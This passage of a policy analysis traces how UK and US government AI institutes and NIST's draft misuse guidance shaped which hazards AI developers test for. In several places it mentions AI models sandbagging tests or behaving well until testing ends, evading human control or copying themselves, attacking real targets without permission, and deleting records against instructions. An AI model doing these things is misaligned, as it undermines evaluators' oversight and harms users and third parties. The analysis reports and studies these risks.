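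The US government may have had a larger role. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the government was among Astra's first testers and co-wrote the rules for access to the biology capabilities of another model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If it did co-write those rules, it clearly influenced a safeguard. But a blog post is weak evidence, and "the government" could mean an agency other than the US institute.

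The table lists the changes in these cases. A dash means there is no public evidence of a change linked to the government test.

| Test | Test method | Safeguard | Disclosure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 onwards | – | Developers repaired vulnerabilities | System cards included some findings | The UK institute and the developers |
| Misalignment in Claude models, November 2025 | UK institute added tests for a new subject | – | UK institute published results | UK AISI |
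| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK institute planned defended ranges | – | UK institute published scores and limits | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | – | – | UK institute published scores | AISI |
| Accident with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK institute secured its test environment | – | UK institute disclosed its own incident | UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK institute built a new simulation | – | UK institute published an unfavourable result | UK AISI |

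### Secret results and routine tests

These cases are a small part of the total. According to NIST, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That figure includes tests done after release, so the number done before release is lower.

Critics can object that developers control much of what these numbers measure, because a company chooses which model and version to submit and how long before release. The post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the first model of that name, argued that the UK institute seemed to have had only shallow access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post inferred the shallow access from Anthropic not having claimed anything better, which is reasonable but not conclusive. If the inference was right, the institute could have missed abilities that users would discover later.

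For most of the 40 evaluations, secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing whether the testing led to important changes, small repairs or nothing. The UK institute kept its biology results private, OpenAI left the o1 results out of its system card, and in June 2026 the US administration stopped its institute from publishing assessments of models. The US agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

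Companies' choice of which models to submit for testing may be a smaller problem than secrecy. The government did test Mythos Preview and Astra, which were among their developers' most capable models and the ones a nervous company would have had most reason to hold back. Companies could still limit testers' access or time.

Repeated testing can change a company's habits even when each result stays secret. After several launches, a developer expects the UK institute to test its strongest model for cyber offence and try to get past the model's safeguards. The developer would rather find the problems first, so it builds its own tests, hires people to run them and plans time for them before each release. Dropping the subject would then mean dismantling a team and explaining the decision to a government partner.

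If this happens, it favours some hazards over others. In the UK institute's index, most posts about tests of a named model concern cyber offence or misalignment. Its studies of human influence, including those on persuasion and on chatbots as a source of political information, are listed as general research. Few of the posts about named models cover biology either, but the institute has an obvious reason to keep those results private. It has much less reason to hide a finding that a new model flatters its users. So companies have probably faced less regular testing for manipulation and less pressure to build teams for it.

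There is little evidence for the argument from habit in the case of cyber offence, though it is plausible. All five large developers compared earlier already tracked that hazard in their first frameworks. A company whose model can break into a browser by itself would also have strong reasons to test for cyber offence without any government involvement. Repeated testing is more likely to have made the tests harder and kept the subject prominent than to have led any developer to start tracking it.

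A developer could help settle the matter by publishing its internal test plans from before and after its first government evaluation. If the later plan contained a subject or method that the government testers had introduced, that would be much better evidence of their influence than another count of evaluations.

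## What NIST AI 800-1 asked developers to evaluate

Pre-deployment tests reach only the companies that agree to them, but any developer can use written guidance to plan its own tests long before outsiders see a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a draft of such guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST numbered the draft AI 800-1. The institute released a much longer draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025.

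Both drafts are voluntary, and neither contains a fixed list of hazards. The institute described a procedure developers could use to make their own lists, and gave examples of what they might include. The procedure still favours some hazards, because it starts from a person or group who would misuse the model on purpose.

### Seven objectives

The January 2025 draft has seven objectives:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before building a model, work out who might use it to cause harm, how, and how bad the harm would be.
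2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** Decide which safeguards each dangerous ability would require.
3. **Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.** Stop outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing it.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** Test the model's abilities, and have red teams attack its safeguards.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.** Add safeguards, and change or delay the release if they are not good enough.
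6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** Watch for abuse after release, and protect outside researchers who report problems.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices.** Publish regular reports on risks, tests and safeguards.

Objective 1 matters most for the choice of hazards, because the tests under Objective 4 measure abilities a developer has already linked to a risk. If the developer doesn't identify a hazard under Objective 1, nothing later in the guidance would lead it to test for that hazard.

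### How a developer builds its list

The developer first forecasts what its planned model will be able to do. It collects evidence on "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar abilities, including how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggested looking at much weaker models. If a weak model already poses a risk, the developer should prioritize that risk when testing the stronger one. If the forecast is uncertain, the developer should consider measuring the model's abilities more often during development.

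Before training begins, the developer writes a set of threat profiles. Each one identifies:

- who might misuse the model;
- the chain of tasks they would have to complete;
- how the model's abilities bear on each task;
- the harm that could result.

One ability may need several profiles because different actors would use it differently. If a model can find software vulnerabilities, for example, a criminal gang would not use it in the same way as a hostile state. The developer should also record why it thinks its set of profiles is broad enough and how it will add new ones.

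For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It should therefore take account of older models and other software, how many people have a motive, physical obstacles such as controls on laboratory materials, and how well society could defend itself. The institute also suggested that developers compare their past predictions with the real effects of proxy models where they can, since they could otherwise misjudge the same hazard for years.

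### A pathogen, a campaign and an accident

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, is about to train a new model and applies this procedure to three hazards.

One is that a small group might use the model to help make a pathogen. The group would have to learn a procedure, obtain materials, make the procedure work in a laboratory and release the result. Larkspur's experts guess that without help the group would have chances of 10%, 50%, 20% and 50% at these steps, or a 0.5% chance of completing all four. Web search and older models already raise the chance of learning the procedure to 30%, and the overall chance to 1.5%. The new model would raise them to 40% and 2%. Its marginal risk is half a percentage point, although the group would be four times as likely to succeed as it would be with no help.

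The result depends heavily on which steps the model helps with. If the model also doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, from 20% to 40%, the overall chance would be 4% and the marginal risk would be five times as large. A company that tested only textbook knowledge would miss most of the danger. Larkspur would also have to estimate how often such groups try and how many people an attack would kill. These estimates would be rough because, as the institute acknowledged, there is little historical data on such attacks. Larkspur can still complete the profile, and the hazard clearly belongs on its list.

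Another hazard is mass manipulation. For example, a hostile group might want people in a coastal city to ignore an evacuation order before a hurricane. Larkspur can fill in this profile too. The group would write messages, run fake accounts and adapt to people's replies. The model could help with all of this, and people could drown. The misuse is deliberate and threatens public safety, so it falls within the guidance's scope, although the institute did not name manipulation among its examples.

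The risk is hard to estimate. The group could already hire writers or use an older model, so the new model might add little. Larkspur would also have to work out how many of the people who stayed at home would have left without the messages. Under the guidance, it could defend putting manipulation near the top of its list, putting it near the bottom, or leaving it off.

The last hazard is an accident. A hospital asks Larkspur's model to speed up a database without altering any records, and the model deletes thousands of them. Patients could be seriously harmed, but nobody misused the model, so Larkspur has no threat actor to name and can't complete even the first part of a threat profile. Both drafts exclude accidental harm from AI. The January draft makes a small exception in its appendix on chemical and biological risk, where developers may also consider harm that researchers cause unintentionally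 because they lack safety expertise. That exception doesn't cover a model that acts against its instructions.

The exclusion applies even though the institute's definition of a dual-use foundation model, taken from Biden's 2023 executive order, includes models that can evade human control through deception. The definition determines which models the guidance covers, while a separate section on scope determines which risks developers should manage. If Larkspur's model can hide from its operators, the guidance applies to it. Larkspur should then consider whether a criminal might use that ability, perhaps by telling the model to copy itself onto other people's computers and avoid detection. The guidance gives Larkspur no reason to consider whether the model might do this without being told.

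A developer that took its list of hazards only from NIST AI 800-1 would therefore include weapons and cyber offence, but would have little reason to include a model escaping on its own. The July 2026 accident at the UK institute, in which models attacked real targets while trying to solve a test, would not fit a threat profile either. Most safety frameworks, however, cover autonomy, so their developers must have had another source for it, most likely METR's earlier work.

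### Appendices on weapons and hacking

The January draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. Together they run to about 28 pages, longer than the main text. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* calls these areas "high-priority public safety and national security domains".

In the chemical and biological appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It then listed barriers that a model might lower, some technical, such as troubleshooting in a laboratory, and others operational, such as finding equipment. A model might also motivate someone who would otherwise not have tried, by making a complicated process look manageable.

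The institute recommended several kinds of test and thought uplift studies generally gave better evidence than experts' opinions of a model's answers. It advised developers to look closely at the best performers in these studies, because a small average improvement could hide a few people who became much more dangerous. For safety, participants could work with a harmless virus that poses similar technical problems to a dangerous one. A developer that cannot afford laboratory work could compare its model with one that others have already tested in a laboratory. If its model does much worse than the tested one on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the risk may be manageable.

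In the appendix, the institute also suggested that US government bodies could provide developers with threat profiles for their evaluations, and that developers could consult officials before publishing sensitive findings. This supports the explanation that national-security officials shaped the list, because providing threat profiles would let them influence a company's tests directly. But the suggestions came in a draft and concerned a hazard that Anthropic and OpenAI had been tracking since 2023. Officials could have changed which attackers and scenarios these companies considered, but the hazard was already on their lists.

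For cyber offence, the institute described three ways a model could increase the number or success of attacks:

- **Automation.** The same attackers carry out more attacks because the model saves them time.
- **Attainment.** Attackers succeed more often because they can use better techniques.
- **Accessibility.** More people become able to attack.

In NIST AI 800-1's example of automation, a model takes over a task that uses 20% of the average attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks already cost a country $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the model adds $250 million. The institute warned that real effects would probably not be so simple. The damage could be smaller if the extra targets were harder to break into, or larger if quicker attacks attracted more criminals.

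This method suits common crimes with a known cost. For a rare disaster, the institute suggested multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. With either method, cyber offence is easier to quantify than manipulation, because companies and governments already collect figures on attacks and losses. Estimates of marginal risk will tend to be firmer for hazards with good baseline data, and developers may then pay more attention to those hazards.

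Persuasion appears in the cyber appendix as part of hacking. One suggested measure is whether a model can write a more persuasive phishing email than a human expert. The institute noted that automated tests of social engineering were less mature than other cyber tests because they have to assess how a model interacts with people. A developer that followed this advice might build a good test of persuasion without treating manipulation as a separate hazard.

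Both drafts give sexual imagery less attention. They name child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent as current harms from misuse, but neither harm has its own appendix. The January draft's practical advice includes removing known images from training data and testing whether a model makes explicit videos of adults, as partial evidence of whether it could make them of children.

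This is one of the few places where the guidance and the developers' frameworks clearly differ. The institute listed such imagery alongside weapons and cyber attacks in its opening examples, but only a few frameworks cover child sexual exploitation. If developers had been copying the institute's examples, more of them would probably have added it. They may handle it through content rules and existing criminal law, and most frameworks reserve their thresholds for harm on a much larger scale. The difference is therefore evidence against the institute's influence on the frameworks, but we can't infer much from it about how seriously companies take the problem.

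The appendix topics closely follow the testing tasks in the White House memorandum of October 2024, which the January draft cites as one of its legal bases. The draft mentions nuclear and radiological weapons but has no appendix on them. The memorandum also covered autonomy, which had no obvious place in a guide to deliberate misuse.

### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
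|---|---|---|
| Opening examples of misuse | Weapons, cyber attacks, sexual imagery, "deception and obfuscation" | Weapons, cyber attacks, sexual imagery |
| Risks left out | Names bias, discrimination and hallucination; also excludes accidents | Excludes accidents; no longer names bias |
| Planning | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to each dangerous ability, considering the company's risk tolerance |
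| Risk too high before release | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Safeguards too weak during development | Change the plan, or do not develop the model | Change the plan, and delay development if necessary |
| Red teams | Use independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Information on risk management | Share it with independent recipients who can expose failings | Share it with other organisations to advance AI safety |

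The change to thresholds matters most here. Under the July draft, a developer would have written a threat profile, set a threshold for it and measured the model against that threshold, which comes close to making every profile a tracked category. Under the January draft, the developer would still test the model and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but would not have to say in advance how much risk was too much. The institute therefore gave more detailed advice on how to test but weaker advice on how to act on the results.

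The January draft weakened some of the guidance, but it still advises developers to adjust or halt work on a model if the model might be stolen and its safety depends on secrecy. It also gives more detail on timing, advising developers to write their threat profiles before training starts.

The removal of "deception and obfuscation" is harder to interpret. Biden's order used these words for models that evade human control. The July draft treated them as a kind of misuse, which a reader could have taken to include disinformation. The institute may have removed the words because they were unclear, but this also removed the opening example closest to manipulation. The removal came in the last days of the Biden administration, so the new government's priorities didn't cause it.

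The January draft doesn't mention bias, but this made no practical difference. The July draft had mentioned bias only to say it was out of scope, and both drafts refer developers to other government guidance on such risks.

NIST also highlighted the January draft's greater emphasis on marginal risk. In the July draft, developers already had to compare a model with other tools available to an attacker. The January draft limits the scope of the whole document to the risk a model adds. That helps developers who publish their model's weights, because they can argue that anything their model does is already possible with another free model. It could also weaken the guidance over time. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each may add very little marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing.

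### What commenters asked for

Comments on the July draft closed on 9 September 2024. NIST received responses from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and said their feedback had improved the January draft. Some of the requests are public, so readers can compare them with what the institute did.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, responded in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). SIIA wanted the institute to admit how limited the methods for measuring misuse risk were, and to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. SIIA also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

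The January draft does much of what the trade body wanted, in different words. The institute added a note that developers might not be able to fully achieve some objectives with current science, in which case the practices would mainly help them make progress. It also told developers to meet the objectives in whatever way they considered appropriate and proportionate to their models' risks. But it did not adopt the label, and it removed the word "aspirational" from the July definition of an objective.

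The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations" in the January draft. A lobby group has an interest in claiming success, but NIST's own summary lists changes to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models, which is what such a group would want. The institute also had another source for these ideas. On marginal risk, the January draft cites a 2024 report on open models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

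Other groups had mixed results. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after release, and for attention to systems of several AI agents, where misuse of one could spread to others. The July draft already suggested reporting incidents to public databases. The January draft adds reporting channels for the public and suggests sharing verified reports with other developers. Its cyber appendix discusses how a model might automate a whole attack, which is a different problem from misuse spreading between agents.

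In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The US institute kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that places them along that lifecycle.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned about AI that escapes human control. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse but said that developers would also need guidance on accidents and misalignment in the future. This request would have done the most to widen the range of hazards, but the January draft did not widen it. Leaving accidents out again was not exactly a refusal, since MIRI had asked for future guidance.

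Schuett, Williams and colleagues responded for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Their co-author Anderljung had helped to shape the field as lead author of the 2023 proposal for frontier AI regulation.

These comparisons suggest that industry had some influence on how demanding the guidance was. The changes on flexibility and open models match what industry groups wanted, and several others, such as the removal of thresholds and cancelled releases, would probably have pleased them. But officials may have had the same doubts, so a match does not prove that a particular comment caused a change. There is less evidence that the comments affected the choice of hazards. The two hazards that gained appendices were already in the July draft, and the White House had made them priorities in the meantime.

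### Ideas from the developers

The footnotes are firmer evidence that industry influenced the draft. In the July version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to document their key threat profiles, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a similar policy from Magic, a smaller AI company. The institute was therefore using companies' own lists as examples of the threat profiles it wanted developers to produce. For advice on monitoring misuse, it cited policies that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others had written for the Bletchley summit.

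The method was not new either. It closely resembles the testing plan in Anthropic's first framework, so the institute did not need to persuade Anthropic to use it. The institute made the approach more systematic and offered it to everyone, which could be valuable for a company without Anthropic's staff.

The January draft no longer cites the companies' frameworks as examples of threat profiles, but it still relies on developers' work elsewhere, including an updated version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's study of whether a model helps people plan biological attacks, and the system card for o1. It also cites the two institutes' joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the US institute used its test results to write its advice. For example, the draft uses the biology results to argue that easy tests have become less useful, because the best models often match human experts on them.

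### Use by developers and current status

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their first frameworks before July 2024, so they can't have taken their original hazards from this guidance. Of the five companies compared earlier, only Meta and Microsoft published later. Meta's framework appeared 19 days after the January draft and requires a hazard to be "net new", which closely resembles marginal risk. However, 19 days is very little time to rewrite a company policy, and Meta helped found the AI Alliance, whose comments may have influenced the draft. It is more likely that Meta already held this view and that the January draft moved towards it. Microsoft's framework cites NIST, but for advice on security.

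Much of the guidance came from developers, so similar wording is poor evidence that they adopted it. Better evidence would be a company adding a hazard, a threat profile or a kind of test after July 2024 and naming NIST AI 800-1 as the reason. A smaller company writing its first framework would be the most likely to do this, since it would have the fewest methods of its own.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, one of the legal bases for the guidance, five days after NIST released the draft on 15 January 2025. The draft also rests on an act of Congress, the National AI Initiative Act, so rescinding the order did not automatically end the work. NIST updated its notice on 4 February, under the new administration, and still invited comments until 15 March.

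The guidance was still a draft that summer. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidance as an active initiative as of 14 August 2025, but does not show whether the institute later finished it, replaced it or let it lapse. A final version would also have been voluntary, but some companies may have been waiting for one before changing their procedures.

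## How the institutes' remits changed from 2025

The UK government renamed its institute in February 2025, and the US government renamed its own that June. Both governments now described their institutes mainly in terms of security. The UK government said its institute would not focus on bias, but staff there continued to study manipulation and autonomy. The US institute's remit changed more, as the Commerce Department left autonomy out of the hazards it named for the institute and told staff to examine foreign models. In 2026, President Trump gave the main decisions about cyber offence to another agency.

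### The AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote ten days later to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

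Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would study crime and security with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and staff would take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. At the end of the letter, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The exclusion of bias mostly confirmed a choice the institute had already made. Its staff had tested a model for biased career advice by February 2024, but they did not mention bias when they described their priorities in October 2024.

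*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) suggests that the change was part of a British strategy of following President Trump. The timing fits, since Trump had just rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But the institute had already stopped listing bias among its priorities before Trump won the November 2024 election, so his return can't explain that omission, though it may explain why ministers announced the exclusion so openly.

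### The dispute over bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its AI institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with these harms.

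Kyle's letter partly answers this last point. He wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the whole economy adopt AI safely. These programmes may help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool more than testing a frontier model would. But as Kyle describes them, neither involves testing models before release. The institute had the access to do that, and the government didn't say anyone else would use such access to look for bias.

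The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, instead insisted in the government's announcement, which Meyer quotes, that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". This reasonably describes the results the institute published in 2024, which covered weapons, cyber offence, agents and safeguards, but it is wrong about the institute's remit. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine bias and misinformation, its founding document listed both, and Hogarth had named societal impacts as one of its areas in February 2024. Meyer points out that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects.

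Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent. If so, the critics had lost a stated commitment to work on bias, but no existing research. The loss still mattered because, after February 2025, campaigners could no longer hold the government to that commitment by asking why the institute had published so little on bias.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worried that superficial tests would give frontier models used in defence a "clean chit" before they were ready. Her statement, which does not mention bias, welcomed signs that the government institute might investigate such uses, where the models' own weaknesses could endanger national security, for instance if an adversary extracted sensitive data from them. She wanted safety evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships.

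Neither Kyle's letter nor Hogarth's remark addresses her objection, which applies to the hazards the institute kept in its remit. The institute depends on developers for access and works with some of them on fixes, so it can't easily be as independent as she wanted. However, it has published results developers would probably have preferred to keep quiet, such as GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in simulations.

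### The UK agenda after the renaming

In May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published a research agenda covering six areas of risk. The table compares the agenda with Kyle's letter and with later work listed in the institute's index.

| Hazard | Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Examples of later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Named | Dual-use science | Studies of biological AI models, October 2026 |
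| Cyber offence | Named | Cyber misuse | Imitation company networks for models to attack |
| Fraud and other crime | Named, with a new team | Criminal misuse | Tests based on three fraud and cybercrime scenarios |
| Autonomy | Raised as a possible risk from models themselves | Autonomous systems | Tests of whether agents can escape a closed environment |
| Manipulation | Not mentioned | Human influence | Studies of persuasion, flattery and disclosure |
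| Wider effects on society | Not mentioned | Societal resilience | A study of 177,000 tools for AI agents |
| Bias | Excluded | Not a risk area | No post in the index names it as its subject |

The institute's 2025 agenda also added to its October 2024 criteria by giving weight to risks that "the most advanced AI capabilities" especially worsen. This gives the institute a reason to treat manipulation and bias differently, because a more capable model may well be better at changing people's minds but isn't necessarily more biased than a weaker one.

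It is less clear how far the criteria cover manipulation. In one passage the institute says it considers risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, but in another it describes its areas as risks that could do both. A chatbot that makes millions of users unhealthily dependent on it could meet the first test but not the second. The institute has studied such relationships, so its staff seem to apply the looser test.

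Societal resilience was a new research activity for 2025, so the institute's scope grew in this area after the renaming. Staff planned to track how people and businesses use AI, through data, interviews and field observation. The risks they listed, few of which would normally come under national security, include people relying too heavily on AI, many agents interacting in ways that destabilise markets, and job losses that threaten the economy.

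Some of the earlier work on society also continued. UK AISI opened a grant scheme for "systemic" AI safety in October 2024 and announced 20 awards in April 2025. This is probably the scheme Meyer had in mind. In February 2026 the institute reported a pilot study, conducted with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI helps people with common workplace tasks.

### Crime and autonomy

The criminal misuse team's early tests measured whether a model would help with a crime, not how dangerous its help would be. Staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical assistance with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without setting off its internal controls. Some requests were openly criminal, and others could have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set, put them to several models, and had another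 model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

The AI Security Institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and single requests. They also didn't measure how much the answers would help a criminal, so the institute planned studies comparing people who use a model with people who search the internet. It shares the gaps it finds with developers, who can train their models to refuse more reliably.

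As with bias, a developer would struggle to set a capability threshold for criminal misuse, because a fairly weak model can explain how to embezzle money. Ministers included criminal misuse in the remit and excluded bias because of what they thought a security body was for, not because criminal misuse was easier to fit into a safety framework.

The institute's later work covered autonomy, although the announcement gave little sign of it. Meyer wrote, understandably at the time, that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the possibility of AI running out of control. However, Kyle raised the subject in his letter, and the agenda made it one of the six areas. Staff borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to map how control over a model might fail. They then planned tests of what a model can do and of what it tends to do when nobody tells it to misbehave.

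One of their main concerns was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might do this when it recognises that it is being tested, or it might behave well until it sees evidence that the date is late enough for testing to have finished. Either would undermine every other test the institute runs, including those for weapons and hacking. That makes autonomy hard to separate from security, which may be one reason the institute kept studying autonomy after it was renamed.

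UK AISI kept spending on the subject. It later tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and in February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, announced its first 60 grants. UK AISI said new partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million.

### Human influence

The UK institute's work on manipulation, or human influence, covers three risks. A model might openly persuade or deceive someone. A user might form a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot, which would make them easier to manipulate. Or a model might steer people without their noticing, for commercial or political purposes.

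The AI Security Institute mainly studies these risks through laboratory experiments with human volunteers. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender through an open-ended text conversation. The other player is told either to be honest or to lie, and either player can be a chatbot. By running many rounds with different combinations, staff can compare how well humans and chatbots lie and detect lies. They can also look for groups of people whom a chatbot deceives more easily. The lies are about something trivial, so the volunteers come to no harm.

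Staff justified this research on security grounds. They described the abilities in the game as a critical step in the events that could lead to loss of control, and planned to apply their knowledge of human influence to the risk of social engineering in cyber attacks. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it included persuasion in its first framework. But the agenda also covers questions with no obvious link to security, such as whether a chatbot's advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people worse off.

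The plan to study career advice shows how the institute's interests had changed. In 2024, staff tested whether a model steered teenagers towards different jobs depending on their parents' wealth. Under the new agenda, they plan to study whether following a model's career advice improves or harms a user's wellbeing. That study might reveal unequal treatment, but only if staff compared the advice given to different groups.

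Publication on human influence increased after the renaming. UK AISI labels five posts in its index as human influence, and four of them date from September 2025 or later:

- **Political information, September 2025.** A large study of people using chatbots to look for political information asked whether the chatbots inform voters or mislead them.
- **Persuasion, December 2025.** The journal *Science* published the institute's large-scale experiments on what makes conversational models persuasive.
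- **Flattery, April 2026.** Staff found that the way users phrase their input affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.
- **Disclosure, June 2026.** A test called RealityTest measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. Staff based it on the ways real users probe a system's identity, and it covers five languages in both text and speech.

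The disclosure test builds on the institute's earlier survey of more than a thousand people, which found that most UK respondents wanted AI systems to say that they are not human and to refrain from expressing emotions. RealityTest checks whether systems do the first. Covering speech matters because callers have fewer clues from a synthetic voice than readers have from text. A system that answers honestly in one language also may not do so in another.

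These studies are strong evidence that the institute continued its work on manipulation after it was renamed. They don't show that manipulation had the same priority as weapons or cyber offence, because the index does not list funding or staff numbers for each area.

### The American remit of June 2025

The US announced its change more bluntly. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. National security nevertheless remained the institute's main reason for testing models, and its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

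Biden's memorandum of October 2024 already contained much of the remit, including the institute's role as developers' main contact in government. The two differ mostly in what the tests should cover.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's remit, June 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | The only ability in the benchmark |
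| Chemical and biological misuse | Named | Named | Not covered |
| Autonomy | Named | Not named | Not covered |
| Bias and civil rights | "As appropriate" | Not named | Not covered |
| Foreign models | Not among the testing tasks | Named | Not singled out |

Lutnick did not forbid work on autonomy. The words "such as" leave his list open, and loss of control would seem to be a demonstrable risk after incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real targets without permission. The institute also still employed people who cared about the subject, including Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the early tests of autonomy and, according to Transformer, was its head of AI safety in July 2026. The omission of autonomy from the list is therefore better evidence of what the administration wanted to emphasise than of any change in the staff's work.

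Three of the six tasks Lutnick set concern other countries. Staff would compare American and adversary systems, follow the adoption of foreign AI, and assess the state of international competition. They would look for security weaknesses in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to gain access to a system or make it misbehave. The institute would also defend the American developers it tests, by representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

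The remit also covers "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems, which is the closest it comes to manipulation. If a Chinese model and an American model both slanted their answers about an election towards the same candidate, the institute would have a clear instruction to investigate the Chinese model but no matching instruction for the American one, although the effect on a voter could be identical. Lutnick also listed "covert, malicious behavior" only as a danger of adversaries' systems. By contrast, Biden's memorandum required staff to find out whether frontier models could act maliciously by themselves, and the first models they tested were American.

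### New agreements and fewer public reports

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the US institute to lead evaluations related to national security. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 testing agreements to match the plan's priorities by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core function, testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, had stayed largely the same.

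The White House then began to limit what the institute could say in public. Officials told it to take down its announcement of the new agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order, but the institute continued testing internally.

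Some assessments still appeared after the reported halt. NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released about a week later, on 16 June. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with the US institute on the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both models are foreign, so officials may have wanted to stop the publication of results on American models in particular, though two cases are too few to be sure.

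Officials had reportedly linked the halt to work on the executive order, and they finished the order's testing framework by early August. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The halt evidently continued after the framework was finished, since the Associated Press still described the institute in November as having stopped publishing its research.

OpenAI supported the institute and discussed with officials the importance of preserving the institute's power, according to Hindustan Times. The institute tests OpenAI's models, but it was familiar and couldn't block a release, whereas analysts thought security officials might slow one down if they judged a model risky. A developer's support for a government tester is therefore weak evidence that the tests are demanding.

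### A secret benchmark for hacking

In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to create a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would consult the national cyber director and others, then decide which models had reached the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".

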